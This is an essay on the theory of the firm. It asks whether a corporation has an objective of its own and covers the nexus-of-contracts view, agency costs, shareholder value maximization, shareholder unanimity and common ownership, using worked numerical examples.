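# Whether a business firm has an objective of its own

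## What it would mean for a firm to want something

People often talk about firms the way they talk about people. Journalists write that a carmaker wants to enter India, and union officials complain that an employer cares only about profit. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have long disagreed about whether such sentences describe anything beyond the aims of the people involved. They have also long disagreed about who may set a firm's aim, if it has one. The American law professors Adolf Berle and Merrick Dodd argued over this second question in the early 1930s. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) still treats it as open and calls it a "venerable question".

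Economists usually put the question in terms of an objective function, a rule that gives every option open to a decision-maker a single number, with the highest number for the best option. A list of goals doesn't rank the options when the goals conflict. Suppose a manager has orders to raise profit and cut pollution, and a plan comes up that would increase both. The manager cannot rank that plan against the present one until somebody decides how much extra profit would justify the extra pollution. The economist Michael Jensen argues in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001) that nobody can maximize in two dimensions at once, so purposeful behaviour requires a single-valued objective. That objective can still combine several concerns, as "profit minus damage" does, provided that somebody fixes their weights.

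### The parts of a company

Gindis (2009) points out in *From Fictions and Aggregates to Real Entities* that "firm" is an economist's word with no legal definition, and that it covers a self-employed plumber as well as a major oil company. Nearly all large firms are business corporations, or companies in everyday speech. According to Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017) in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, these companies have much the same legal structure in every market economy.

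A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. The term means less than it seems to. Gindis notes that every corporation is a legal person, while some human beings, including slaves, have not been. Armour and colleagues treat the term as a convenient label for a set of rules about who owns the assets, who can sign for them and how lawsuits proceed. In practice, these rules keep the company's property separate from its shareholders' property. A bankrupt shareholder's creditors cannot seize the company's trucks, and a bankrupt company's lenders cannot take a shareholder's house.

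Shareholders put up capital and receive shares, which they can usually sell without the company's permission. Shareholders do not run the company. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs the many large American companies incorporated in that state, a board of directors manages the business or directs those who do, and every director must be a human being. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove them, with or without cause. The board appoints managers, such as a chief executive, unless the bylaws provide otherwise. The managers propose and carry out decisions, while the board approves the larger ones and oversees the rest. Only the most fundamental decisions, such as a merger, also need a shareholder vote. Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act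 loyally and carefully, according to *The Delaware Way*, an official state summary of the law.

Most people who deal with a company, other than its shareholders, have claims that a contract fixes in advance. Workers are owed wages, banks are owed interest, and suppliers are owed the price on the invoice. Armour and colleagues count all of them as creditors. Shareholders are paid last. Suppose a company takes in 1,000 in a year and owes 850 to its workers, suppliers and lenders. The remaining 150 belongs to the shareholders. If sales fall by 50 and the bills stay the same, the creditors are still paid in full and the shareholders have 100. If sales fall by 200, the shareholders have nothing and the creditors are 50 short. Economists call whoever gets the remainder the residual claimant, and in most companies that is the shareholders.

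Scholars dispute whether this makes shareholders the owners of the company. Some legal scholars hold that shareholders own only their shares, and that a company cannot be owned because it is a legal person. The economist Langlois (2026), in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, rejects both claims. Contracts cannot cover every future event, so somebody must have the right to decide whatever they leave open. Langlois defines ownership as that right together with a claim on at least some of the residual income. Both sides agree on who elects the board and who gets the residual income, but they disagree about what this implies. Scholars who deny that shareholders are owners often argue that directors should serve a wider set of people.

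### Three senses of having an objective

The statement "the company wants growth" could be about the shareholders, the directors, the chief executive or the founding documents, or about none of them. Three readings matter most, and a firm can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

The owners of a town's twenty bakeries might all set prices by habit. One adds a third to the cost of flour and labour; another copies the shop across the road. Bakeries close if their habits lose money. After some years, an economist who assumes that every surviving bakery maximizes its profit may predict the price of bread very well, although no baker has done the calculation. The bakeries then have an as-if objective, an aim that lets an economist predict what a firm does, whether or not anyone in the firm holds it. Bread prices that differed from the prediction would refute it, but a baker who says "I never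 think about it that way" would not, because the economist has made no claim about anybody's mind.

An assigned objective is an aim set for a firm from outside its daily management, by law, charter or owners. Hart and Zingales imagine a founder who is about to sell all her shares but wants to influence what the company does afterwards. She can write into its charter that future boards should give great weight to the environment, or that the company exists to make money while staying within the law. Some American states offer a ready-made version of the first option called the benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose legally defined goals include a positive effect on society and the environment. An observer can identify a company's assigned objective by reading documents and counting votes, without watching the company at work. Hart and Zingales doubt that shareholders could easily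 enforce such a mission in court.

In the remaining and most demanding sense, a firm has an objective of its own if its decision procedures form and keep an aim that cannot be inferred from the aims of its members. Suppose a brewery nearly failed in the 1970s because of its debts, and its board resolved that it would never again depend on a bank. A budget committee has since rejected any plan that needs a loan, and managers train their successors to draft plans accordingly. Everyone who voted for the resolution has retired. Each of the present directors would privately be happy to borrow to build a new plant, but each takes the rule as given. An observer who knew only what these people want would predict a loan, and would have to know the brewery's procedures to predict that it stays out of debt.

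A sceptic can reply that the brewery contains nothing except people following a rule because they expect one another to follow it. Gindis reconstructs a version of this argument that legal theorists had more than a century ago. The German jurist Otto von Gierke and his English translator, Frederic Maitland, held that a corporation is a living thing with a body and a will of its own. Arthur Machen, writing in 1911, agreed that a corporation is a real entity, distinct from the sum of its members, but denied that it has any will. A firm can outlast every person in it, replacing its staff one by one while its routines continue, and Gindis takes this persistence as one reason to regard firms as real. Machen's distinction is still useful here, because a firm could be real and have no aims at all.

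The examples show that a firm can have an objective in some of these senses but not others. The bakeries act as if they maximized profit, though nobody assigned them that task and no procedure holds them to it. The brewery's procedures keep it averse to debt, though its present owners never instructed it to be. It also behaves as if it were averse to debt, since an aim maintained by a firm's procedures normally affects what the firm does. But a firm may also settle on an aim and then be too badly run to pursue it.

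A firm can be assigned an objective that its behaviour doesn't match. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives an example by comparing a manager who owns a whole company with one who has sold part of it. Suppose an expensive office carpet costs the company 1,000, does nothing for the business and is worth 960 to the manager. A manager who owns every share bears the full 1,000 and doesn't buy it. After selling 5 percent of the shares to outsiders, the same manager bears only 950 of the cost and buys it. Even if the outside shareholders have given clear instructions to make the company as valuable as possible, it is now worth 1,000 less than it could be. Jensen and Meckling add that a larger problem is probably that a manager with a smaller stake has less reason to go to the trouble of finding profitable new ventures. Outsiders can watch the manager more closely, but that also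 costs money, so some of the lost value is usually not recovered.

### What firms pursue and what they ought to pursue

The carpet is evidence about what managers do, but not about what they ought to do. Similarly, a good argument that companies should protect rivers gives no reason to expect that they will. Writers on the firm move quickly between these two kinds of claim, sometimes within a sentence. The word "objective" makes this easy because it can mean either a target somebody has or one they should have.

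Hart and Zingales divide "ought" further, into what the law requires of a board and what managers should do, and they focus mainly on the second. The two can differ, because a law may require something unwise or leave a board free to act badly.

In a 1970 magazine article, which Hart and Zingales quote, the economist Milton Friedman wrote that an executive's responsibility is to run the business as its owners desire, and that their desire "will generally be to make as much money as possible" within the rules of law and ethical custom. This famous sentence combines a claim about whom a manager ought to obey with a factual guess about what owners want. A reader can accept the claim and doubt the guess, which is roughly what Hart and Zingales do.

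### A choice between two processes

An example from Hart and Zingales shows how the main positions differ. A company can choose between two ways of producing the same thing. The dirty process earns a profit of 150, but its pollution does 60 of damage to people outside the company. The clean process earns 100 and does no damage. Total surplus is profit minus damage.

| | Profit | Damage to outsiders | Total surplus |
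|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty process | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| Clean process | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The 60 is an externality, a harm or benefit to outsiders that does not appear in the company's own costs or revenue. Hart and Zingales measure the damage in money so that it can be set against profit, and they assume that it falls on people other than the shareholders, possibly in another country. They also assume that shareholders cannot take the extra 50 from the dirty process and then cheaply undo the pollution.

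Moving from dirty to clean therefore costs the shareholders 50 and spares outsiders 60. A greedy owner and a conscientious one would disagree only when, as here, the clean process earns less than the dirty one and the damage exceeds the profit given up. If the clean process earned 160, both owners would choose it. If the dirty process did only 40 of damage, its total surplus would be 110, against 100 for the clean process, so it would win on both profit and surplus.

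To find the company's as-if objective, an observer would check whether it always chose the more profitable process over a long series of such choices. To find an assigned objective, a lawyer would look at the charter, the statute and any instructions from shareholders. To find an objective of the company's own, someone would study how it reaches decisions and whether those procedures hold it to an aim that its members do not share. All three could be correct and still name different objectives. For instance, a company might have a green charter, a record of choosing the dirty process and a planning committee devoted to growth.

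The five main positions in this debate differ partly because some are about what a company is and others are about what it should do.

Jensen and Meckling regard the company as a legal fiction through which individuals make contracts with one another. On their view it wants neither process, and the one it uses results from what those individuals want and can agree on. Those who hold that a company should maximize its market value, meaning what all of its shares would sell for, choose the dirty process because investors will pay 150 for the shares instead of 100. They leave governments and private individuals to deal with the pollution. Hart and Zingales think a company should serve its shareholders' welfare, which includes their concern for other people as well as their money. The choice then depends on the shareholders, each of whom would vote for the clean process if they gave the damage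 more than five-sixths of the weight they gave profit. Stakeholder theorists hold that a company should serve everyone whose interests its decisions affect, including the people living with the pollution. This favours the clean process unless some other group would lose too much by it. Others think a company can be a group agent, organized so that it forms beliefs and aims and acts on them as one agent. On this view the company may really want one of the two processes, and its directors' private preferences need not reveal which.

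## The view that a firm is a set of contracts and wants nothing

The best-known argument that a firm has no objective began as a criticism of the firm described in economics textbooks, which buys labour and materials, sells goods and maximizes profit. Jensen and Meckling called this firm a "black box" because economists had no theory of how the conflicting aims of the people inside it would lead it to maximize profit. Some economists had already replaced profit with another aim, such as maximizing sales, but Jensen and Meckling gave the firm no aim. They assumed that individuals maximize, and tried to derive a firm's behaviour from what those individuals want and the terms on which they deal with one another.

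### Contracts and the wheat market

Jensen and Meckling were building on two earlier accounts. In 1937 Ronald Coase argued that people form a firm, and let somebody direct the work, when using the market would cost them more. In 1972 Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied that authority set firms apart. They saw employment as a voluntary exchange like any other, and emphasized team production instead. When four people carry a piano upstairs, nobody can tell from the result who slacked, so each of them has a reason to slack. Somebody has to watch them, and that person will do it well if they keep whatever is left after paying the others. In Alchian and Demsetz's classical firm, this person is also the one party common to all the contracts, and can sell the position.

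Jensen and Meckling thought this focus on joint work too narrow. Joint work explains only a small part of what firms do, and the same problems of monitoring and trust arise with suppliers, customers and lenders. They argued that the essence of the firm is contracts in general, and described the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or common party, for contracts among individuals. A legal fiction, in their sense, is an artificial construct that lets the law treat an organization as if it were an individual. The description also fits universities, hospitals, clubs, cities and the Post Office. A private corporation differs from these because it has divisible residual claims, which their holders can generally sell without the other parties' permission.

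They admitted that this definition has "little substantive content". They valued it for the questions it raises, such as why people choose one set of contracts over another and what happens when they do. They also accepted that it makes little sense to ask what is inside a firm and what is outside, a consequence of the definition that many economists reject. For example, a customer who buys a washing machine under guarantee has a continuing contract with the manufacturer, just as an employee does, even though the customer seems to be outside the firm.

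The comparison with a market carries most of the argument. After a bad harvest the price of wheat goes up. Farmers would like it higher still and millers would like it lower, and it settles where the amount on offer equals the amount that buyers will take. Nobody chose that price, and nobody would say that the wheat market wanted it. Jensen and Meckling held that a firm's behaviour comes about in the same way, as people with conflicting objectives reach terms within a framework of contracts. People seldom mistake a market for a person, they observed, but they often make this mistake about organizations. Two questions of the day, "what should be the objective function of the firm" and whether a firm has a social responsibility, were therefore "seriously misleading". (Jensen himself later defended a single corporate objective.)

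### Agency costs

Defenders of this view have to show that individuals' aims and contracts can explain what firms do. Jensen and Meckling's main tool for this is the idea of agency costs. A principal engages another person, the agent, to make decisions on the principal's behalf, but the agent will not always decide as the principal would like. Agency costs are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on guaranteeing good behaviour, and what the principal still loses when the agent's decisions differ from those the principal would want.

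Suppose a founder would like her company to rent a ski lodge for her own use. The lodge would cost the company 100, do nothing for the business and be worth 70 to her. While she owns every share, she declines, because she would bear the full 100. After she sells 40 percent of the shares, the lodge costs her only 60, and she takes it. In general, a manager who holds a fraction α of the shares will take any perk that is worth more to her than α times its cost. This founder would decline the lodge as long as she held more than 70 percent.

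Since the share sale, the company has started spending money on ski lodges, although the founder likes skiing and money just as much as before. To explain this by an objective of the company's own, one would have to say that the objective changed on the day of the sale. Jensen and Meckling explain the spending using only the founder's tastes and the division of the shares.

They also proved that the founder bears the cost of her own future temptation when buyers anticipate it. Buyers who expected no lodge would pay 400 for 40 percent of the company and then see their stake fall to 360, so buyers who expect the lodge offer only 360. The founder ends up with 360 in cash, shares worth 540 and a lodge she values at 70, for a total of 970, compared with 1,000 before the sale. She will sell only if having the cash is worth more to her than the 30 she loses.

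This gives her a reason to limit her own choices. If she could pay 10 for an audit that ruled out the lodge, buyers would pay the full 400 and she would finish with 990. If the audit cost 40, she would finish with 960 and do better to skip it. The company would then be worth 900 instead of 1,000, but the founder and the buyers would have no better arrangement available. For this reason, Jensen and Meckling called a manager's failure to maximize the firm's value "perfectly consistent with efficiency".

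The model is narrow. Its outside shareholders have no votes, care only about money and predict the manager's behaviour correctly on average. It shows that a firm's conduct can change without a change in any aim of the firm, but it cannot show that individual tastes and contracts explain everything firms do.

The same reasoning applies when a manager's tastes are generous, and Jensen and Meckling list charitable contributions among the things managers enjoy at a company's expense. Suppose the founder must choose between the dirty process and the clean one, which earns 50 less and spares outsiders 60 of damage. She would give up 20 of her own money to prevent it. As sole owner she would lose 50 by choosing the clean process, so she chooses the dirty one. With 30 percent of the shares she would lose only 15, so she chooses the clean one. Only her shareholding has changed, though an observer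 might conclude that the company had begun to care about outsiders. The other shareholders lose 35, which is an agency cost. Agency costs include only losses to the parties to the contract, so the 60 that outsiders are spared is not counted.

### Where the definition came from

*On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition* (Gindis, 2020) traces their paper to an invitation in the early 1970s. The economist Karl Brunner wanted a controversial lecture for a seminar in Interlaken, Switzerland, where American economists would meet more left-wing Europeans. He suggested something like Friedman's magazine article on the responsibility of business. Jensen and Meckling agreed with Friedman that executives are the shareholders' agents. But as they worked, they became convinced that profit maximization did not describe what happened in firms, because self-interested people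 were very unlikely to behave as it required. "Firms don't act, only individuals act", Jensen said in a later interview.

Gindis thinks that politics explains why Jensen and Meckling used the phrase "legal fiction", though Jensen does not mention the phrase in his interviews and says little about politics. In 1970 a group backed by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader tried to make General Motors put representatives of civil society on its board. By 1976 Nader was asking a Senate committee to have the federal government charter the largest corporations, granting them privileges in return for meeting certain standards. The law professor Henry Manne told the same committee that only individuals have motivations and responsibilities, and that the corporation is a legal fiction. Jensen and Meckling's paper came out that autumn. Gindis cannot show exactly how they came by the phrase, and Jensen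 does not remember, so the case rests on the timing and on how closely the arguments match.

The two economists soon joined the dispute themselves with a 1978 article, "Can the Corporation Survive?" They argued that any cost the government imposes on a corporation falls on the people who have contracts with it. They also predicted that government would destroy the large corporation by eroding contract rights. That prediction failed, but the argument about costs doesn't depend on it. People do ultimately pay a company's fine, but people also suffer the harm from its pollution. If switching to the clean process would cost shareholders 50, that figure alone doesn't settle whether they should bear that cost or the neighbours should bear 60 of damage.

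According to Gindis, economists cited the definition but made little use of it except to argue against it. Law professors with training in economics built on it throughout the 1980s. They reasoned that if a company is a web of private agreements, then company law exists to help people make such agreements cheaply, and anyone who proposes a new regulation should consider its effect on agency costs. In the 1976 paper, Jensen and Meckling were mostly trying to explain how people respond to incentives, and they left the design of better ones to others. ProMarket (2021) points out that they did not campaign there for independent boards, pay tied to the share price or hostile takeovers, though many people believe they did.

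### The company as a party to its own contracts

A contract needs at least two parties, which is awkward for the view that a firm is nothing but contracts. If each of 100 people had to reach terms with every other, they would need 4,950 agreements. If each deals with one central party, they need only 100. Gindis gives the general formulas, n(n − 1)/2 and n, and complains that writers in this tradition use "set of contracts" and "nexus of contracts" interchangeably. Only a nexus reduces the number of agreements, and a nexus needs something at its centre. Gindis asks how "the firm" can be the common signatory if it is just a word. A person signs for the firm, but when the manager who signed for a loan retires, the bank still has its claim against the company and has none against the manager.

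In *Legal Personhood and the Firm*, Gindis finds Jensen and Meckling ambiguous on this point. They put a legal person at the centre of their theory but denied that it could really have rights or duties, writing in 1983 that firms "can no more be responsible than can a lump of coal". Gindis thinks they were worried about the wrong thing, because calling a company a legal person doesn't imply that it has a mind. The word "person" comes from the Latin for an actor's mask. Legal personhood does mean that a company, unlike a lump of coal, can owe money.

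Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, argue that people could not in practice create this central party by agreement alone. If they could, a defender might answer that the firm still consisted only of contracts. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that a firm is literally a nexus of contracts. To serve as one, it needs managers with the authority to commit it and a pool of assets to back its promises, and they argue that the pool is what people could not create by agreement alone.

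Suppose a baker who has not formed a company wants to promise her flour supplier the first claim on her ovens if she goes bankrupt. Ordinary law gives all her creditors an equal claim on everything she owns, unless they agree otherwise. Her credit-card company is not a party to her contract with the supplier, so that contract cannot weaken the card company's claim. She would have to persuade every personal creditor, present and future, to let the supplier be paid first from the ovens. She would be most tempted to skip this when she was nearly bankrupt and desperate for another loan, which is just when the supplier would need the protection. If she broke her promise, the supplier could sue only her, and she would have no money. If a business had thousands of owners, its suppliers would have to keep track of every owner's private finances.

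Company law solves the problem by giving the company's creditors first claim on its assets, a rule that binds people who never negotiated it. Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that the law of organizations is at its core "property law, not contract law". They think people could arrange most of the rest by contract, including directors' duties and limited liability towards lenders and suppliers, though at some cost. Much of the field accepts their account, and *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017) credits it with "unrivaled supremacy among business law scholars".

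This is a good argument against the claim that a firm consists only of contracts, but a much weaker one against the claim that a firm wants nothing. Jensen and Meckling had already noted that statutes, courts and the police affect which contracts people make, and they could add property law to that list. Owning things is also different from wanting things. *Real Entity Theory Without Metaphysics* (Micheler and Chim, 2025) discusses the views of the law professor Susan Watson, who gives the example of a shelf company, which somebody registers but never uses. It is a full legal person with no staff, business or plans.

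John Moore, an economist whom Gindis quotes, raised the more practical objection that if the boundaries of firms are a mirage, it is hard to see why firms spend so much on merging and breaking up. Jensen and Meckling could reply that a merger changes who holds which rights, and that such changes affect behaviour, as the ski lodge example shows. But this reply relies on distinguishing one firm's assets from another's, so it restores some of the boundary that they had dismissed.

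Lawyers still dispute the contractual view. Stephen Bainbridge, who defends it, warns that people who treat the company as real forget that "corporations do not do things, people do". Micheler and Chim agree that a company can act only through people, but they distinguish the company, a legal vehicle that founders set up under a statute, from the organization that usually operates through it, which has routines and a culture that newcomers pick up. They cite research on twenty-five large European banks that officially stood for integrity and fairness. The research traced much of the conduct behind the banks' scandals to systemic problems that many departments, and often the board, knew about.

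A contractarian can call such routines implicit contracts, because contractarian economists use "contract" for almost any voluntary arrangement. But this makes the theory very hard to test, because if every stable pattern of behaviour counts as a contract, nobody could ever observe a firm that was more than its contracts. A habit that staff pick up without agreeing to it, and that none of them would have chosen, fits the theory badly. Showing that such habits add up to an aim of the group's own would take a further argument.

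### Whether an equilibrium can have an objective

Critics of this view can also use the wheat market. Under textbook conditions, with many buyers and sellers and no effects on outsiders, the price settles where the combined gains of buyers and sellers are as large as possible. No trader aims for this, but an economist can predict how much wheat people will trade by finding the quantity that maximizes those gains. So the market has an as-if objective, and a firm could have one too, even if its behaviour is only the outcome of many people's bargaining.

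Jensen and Meckling partly accepted this. In 1983, as Gindis recounts, Jensen called the profit-maximizing firm a "convenient abstraction" that is useful for some questions, such as how an industry's output responds to a price change. It is less useful for explaining what happens inside a firm. The rule "maximize the company's value" correctly predicts that a sole owner will turn down the ski lodge, but it wrongly predicts that she will still do so after selling 40 percent of her shares.

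Both choices are also predicted by a rule in which the founder maximizes the sum of her share of the company's value and the worth of her perks. When she owns everything, the lodge changes this total by 70 − 100, or −30. When she owns 60 percent, it changes the total by 70 − 60, or +10. The company therefore acts as if it were maximizing something, but the formula contains the founder's tastes and her shareholding, and the weight on the company's value changes whenever she sells shares. A contractarian can accept that the company has this as-if objective and still deny that it has an objective of its own, because anyone could derive the formula from what the founder wanted and what she owned.

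There may be no fixed ranking of options that predicts a company's choices. If a sales director and a finance director take turns winning arguments, for example, those choices may contradict one another. Researchers need evidence, beyond the definition of a firm, to determine how often real firms come close enough to maximizing profit to be usefully modeled that way.

Jensen and Meckling were too quick to dismiss the question of what a firm's objective should be. Founders and shareholders can give a company an aim, and on the contractual view they do so by agreement, like everything else about a firm. The question is then what they should ask their managers to aim at, which we can ask without imagining that the company is a person. A manager choosing between a dirty process and a clean one still needs an answer, and learning that the company itself wants neither doesn't help her.

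## The view that a firm should maximize its market value

According to the best-known view of what a company is for, a manager choosing between a dirty process and a clean one should pick whichever makes the company's shares worth more, which may not be the one that earns more this year. People who buy a share pay for all the profits they expect it to bring, but they value distant profits less than near ones. A drug company that doubles its research budget may lower this year's profit but immediately raise its market value.

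Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, came close to this view by treating executives as employees of the owners, who generally want them to make money within law and custom. But he allowed that people may set up a corporation for another purpose, such as running a hospital or a school, and that its manager should then aim to provide those services.

Friedman objected to executives who use a company for social purposes, for instance by holding down prices to fight inflation, or by cutting pollution further than the law and the company's own interests require. An executive who does this spends money that belongs to shareholders, customers or workers. Friedman compared this to a tax, but one that the executive imposes and spends alone, without the constitutional checks that bind a legislature. Nor was she hired for her knowledge of inflation. He had no objection to executives who give away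 their own income or leave a company they disapprove of, or to a sole proprietor who gives up profit for a good cause, because that money is the proprietor's own. A company that pays for a park in a small town may simply be trying to attract workers, which Friedman regarded as ordinary self-interest under a misleading name.

The comparison with a tax works only if the shareholders did not want their money spent that way. Friedman briefly mentioned a harder case, the campaign at General Motors, in which some of them did. He complained that activist shareholders were trying to make the others contribute to their causes against their will. But a manager who is supposed to follow the owners' wishes has no clear instruction when the owners disagree. Economists have tried to solve this problem by working out when all shareholders, whatever their tastes, would want the same thing from their company.

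### Why shareholders have the votes

Friedman took it for granted that managers answer to shareholders. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) summarizes the usual defence of this arrangement, which starts from the shareholders' position as residual claimants. Contracts at least partly protect workers, customers and lenders, and workers and customers can also leave. Shareholders have little contractual protection and can leave only by selling their shares, which will fetch a low price if the managers are already neglecting them. Their votes and the directors' fiduciary duty make up for this.

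Shareholders also have a good reason to use the votes well. If better planning brings in another 20 at the company that takes in 1,000 a year and owes 850, the shareholders receive all of it. The lenders get the same interest either way, so they have little reason to press for better planning and might veto any risk.

The argument weakens when a company might be unable to pay its debts. Suppose the same company could take a gamble with equal chances of bringing its revenue to 1,160 or 800, which would lower its average revenue by 20. The shareholders would get either 310 or nothing, an average of 155, up from the 150 they have now. They gain even though average revenue falls, because the creditors lose 50 if the gamble fails. *Corporate law and Residual Claimants* objects more broadly that employees, creditors, suppliers, customers and the government as tax collector often gain substantially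 when a firm does well and suffer when it does badly. Hart and Zingales accept that founders may choose to give votes to groups that contracts protect poorly, though most founders give them to shareholders.

The residual-claimant argument is a good one for a solvent company whose workers, lenders and suppliers have decent contracts. It explains why shareholders should have control, but not what they will ask for once they have it.

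### How owners with different tastes can agree

Suppose a company with two equal owners can pay 100 now for a project that will certainly return 121 in a year. Anyone can borrow or lend at 10 percent interest. At that rate, 121 next year is worth 121 ÷ 1.1 = 110 today, so the project adds 10 to the company's value. One owner is impatient and wants to spend everything now, while the other is patient and wants to save everything for next year. Each has 100 in hand and would have to put 50 into the project.

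The impatient owner has no reason to vote no, even though the project takes money today and pays it back later. She can put in her 50, borrow 55 against the 60.5 she will receive, and spend 105 today. Next year the 60.5 exactly repays the loan with interest. The patient owner puts in 50 and lends his other 50, which grows to 55. With his 60.5 from the project, he has 115.5 next year.

| | Without the project | With the project |
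|---|---|---|
| Impatient owner's spending today | 100 | 105 |
| Patient owner's spending next year | 110 | 115.5 |

Both owners want the project because it makes each of them richer by 5 in today's money, and each can borrow or lend to spend that gain whenever they like. An owner who planned to spend half now and half later would want it for the same reason. The manager needs to know only the interest rate and the cash flows, not which owner is patient.

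The reasoning goes back at least to the economist Irving Fisher's separation theorem of 1930, which Vravosinos, in *Corporate control under common ownership*, treats as an early source of the standard assumption that firms maximize their own profit. In the general version, each shareholder buys the best combination of goods they can afford at current prices. A decision that raises the company's value increases each shareholder's wealth in proportion to their shares. If the decision changes no prices, shareholders can still buy everything they could before, with money left over. Grossman and Stiglitz (1977), in *On Value Maximization and Alternative Objectives of the Firm*, describe this as an outward shift of each person's budget line, with its slope unchanged. If the decision also harms nobody else, even a shareholder who cares about other people has no reason to oppose it.

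This result requires three conditions. Competition must be perfect, so that no company is large enough to affect any price. Markets must be complete, meaning that people can trade every good for delivery at every date and in every circumstance, including money payable only if it rains. There must also be no externalities. Hart and Zingales point out that under these conditions a company's value to its shareholders equals its contribution to society. If the company disappeared, its shareholders would lose that amount and nobody else would be affected.

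This is the strongest case for maximizing market value, since it gives managers one aim that serves every owner and harms no one. But it depends heavily on its conditions. If the impatient owner had to pay 25 percent interest to borrow, she could borrow only 48.4 against the 60.5 she would receive next year. The project would leave her with 98.4 to spend today instead of 100, so she would vote against it.

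### Owners who are also customers, workers or neighbours

A company with market power can change the prices its shareholders pay. Grossman and Stiglitz imagine a single carmaker that can produce only blue cars or only pink ones. Blue cars are more popular and would make the company more valuable, but a shareholder who badly wants a pink car may vote for pink, even at a considerable loss in market value.

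The same conflict arises over price. Suppose a ferry company sells 100,000 trips a year at 10 each. If it charged 9, it would sell 110,000 trips, and its revenue would fall by 10,000 while its costs stayed the same. A shareholder with a thousandth of the shares would lose 10 a year in profit. If she takes the ferry thirty times a year, she would save 30 on tickets, so she wants the lower price, while a shareholder who never uses the ferry wants the higher one. Likewise, a shareholder of General Motors who also works there may want higher wages than would maximize profit.

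Hart and Zingales think such conflicts are minor in practice. They know of no case in which shareholders pushed a firm to cut its prices because they bought its product. They see one important exception, which is that workers whose pensions are invested in shares have pressed companies to treat workers better.

Pollution is a more serious problem for the result, because a decision that raises the company's value can leave somebody worse off. A tax can solve this. If the government charged the company 60 for the damage from the dirty process and paid the money to the people harmed, the dirty process would earn 90 after tax and the clean one 100. A manager who cared only about market value would choose the clean process, and nobody would have a reason to object. Some people want companies to act before governments do. Friedman replied that these people have failed to persuade a majority of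 their fellow citizens. His reply is less convincing for climate change, because voters in one country cannot regulate polluters in another.

### When investors cannot buy the protection they want

Real investors cannot buy most of the promises that complete markets would offer, such as money payable only in a drought. Zierhut and Hara (2025), in *Shareholder Unanimity*, explain that "maximize profit" is then not well defined. A company cannot look up the market value of a plan whose results would differ from anything investors already trade.

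Suppose that shares in a farm company are the only investment available. The company can plant one of its many fields with a crop that will be worth 100 next year if the year is wet and 50 if it is dry, or with a hardier crop that will be worth 70 either way. It has two owners. One also grows vegetables and would be short of money in a drought, so she would pay 0.7 today for each unit of money she would receive in a dry year and only 0.2 for each unit in a wet one. The other runs a hotel that does badly in the rain, and he would pay 0.3 for each unit in a dry year and 0.4 in a wet one.

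| | Value to the vegetable grower | Value to the hotel owner |
|---|---|---|
| Present crop | 100 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.7 = 55 | 100 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.3 = 55 |
| Hardier crop | 70 × 0.2 + 70 × 0.7 = 63 | 70 × 0.4 + 70 × 0.3 = 49 |

They agree about the present crop because both can trade shares in it at a market price, but they disagree about the hardier crop, which has no market price.

In 1974 the economist Jacques Drèze proposed a way to decide such cases. The company averages its owners' private valuations of each plan, weighted by their shares, and picks the plan with the highest average. If the vegetable grower holds 60 percent, the hardier crop scores 57.4 and wins. She gains 4.8 from the switch and the hotel owner loses 2.4, so she could pay him to agree. If she held only 30 percent, with the same valuations, the hardier crop would score 53.2 and lose. Zierhut and Hara show that once a plan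 is chosen this way, there is no further deal that all the shareholders would prefer. But the company is then maximizing an average of its owners' private valuations, which changes with the list of shareholders.

Hart (1979), in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies*, proved that this problem disappears when every firm is tiny compared with the whole economy. Shareholders then want the highest market value even if markets are incomplete, because an investor with an unusual need will have many others like her. If thousands of vegetable growers wanted protection against drought, they would bid up the shares of any farm that planted the hardier crop, until the field was worth about 63 on the market. The hotel owner, who values that crop at only 49, would also vote for the switch because he could sell his stake at the higher price.

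Grossman and Stiglitz doubted that real shareholders agree so closely. They observed that voting shares often sell at a different price from non-voting shares, and that shareholders fight over takeovers. If all shareholders wanted the same policy, it would hardly matter who held the votes. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, since a buyer may also pay extra for votes to enjoy the perks of control.

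### Owners who hold shares in rivals

Suppose that cutting fares would raise an airline's profit by 30 and lower its only rival's profit by 50. An investor who owned a tenth of the first airline and nothing else would gain 3 and want the cut. An investor who owned a tenth of each airline would gain 3, lose 5 and oppose it. If all the shareholders held both airlines in equal proportion, they would agree to maximize the airlines' combined value rather than the value of either one.

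Economists call this common ownership. Julio Rotemberg pointed out in 1984 that it need not involve any plot, because investors who spread their money only to reduce risk would also prefer their companies to compete less. Azar models shareholders voting on managers' plans. In the model's extreme case, where every shareholder holds a slice of the whole market, legally separate companies behave as a single firm.

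Investment funds have given this problem practical importance. *Common Ownership* (Ederer and Tecu, 2025) describes a calculation by Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson of how much weight each large American company would give to another's profit if it served its shareholders' whole portfolios. The weight is 0 if the company ignores the other's profit and 1 if it values that profit as much as its own. The average rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. The airline would still cut its fares at a weight of 0.2, since 30 − 0.2 × 50 = 20, but not at 0.7, since 30 − 0.7 × 50 = −5. The calculation uses only ownership records, so it measures a motive but doesn't show whether managers act on it. It also covers many pairs of companies that do not compete.

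Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2014) ran the first direct test in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*. They studied American air fares from 2001 to 2014 and found that fares on a route rose when the airlines serving it came to have more owners in common. They estimated that common shareholders raised fares by 3 to 7 percent.

Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, argued that this link between common ownership and higher fares was probably spurious. The measure of common ownership also depended on each airline's share of the passengers on a route, which fares affect. When they rebuilt the measure with real passenger shares and made-up ownership, it was still associated with higher fares, but it was not when they used real ownership and artificial passenger shares. The link also weakened when they assumed that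 shareholders lose control of a bankrupt airline. At least one major airline was in bankruptcy during half of the period.

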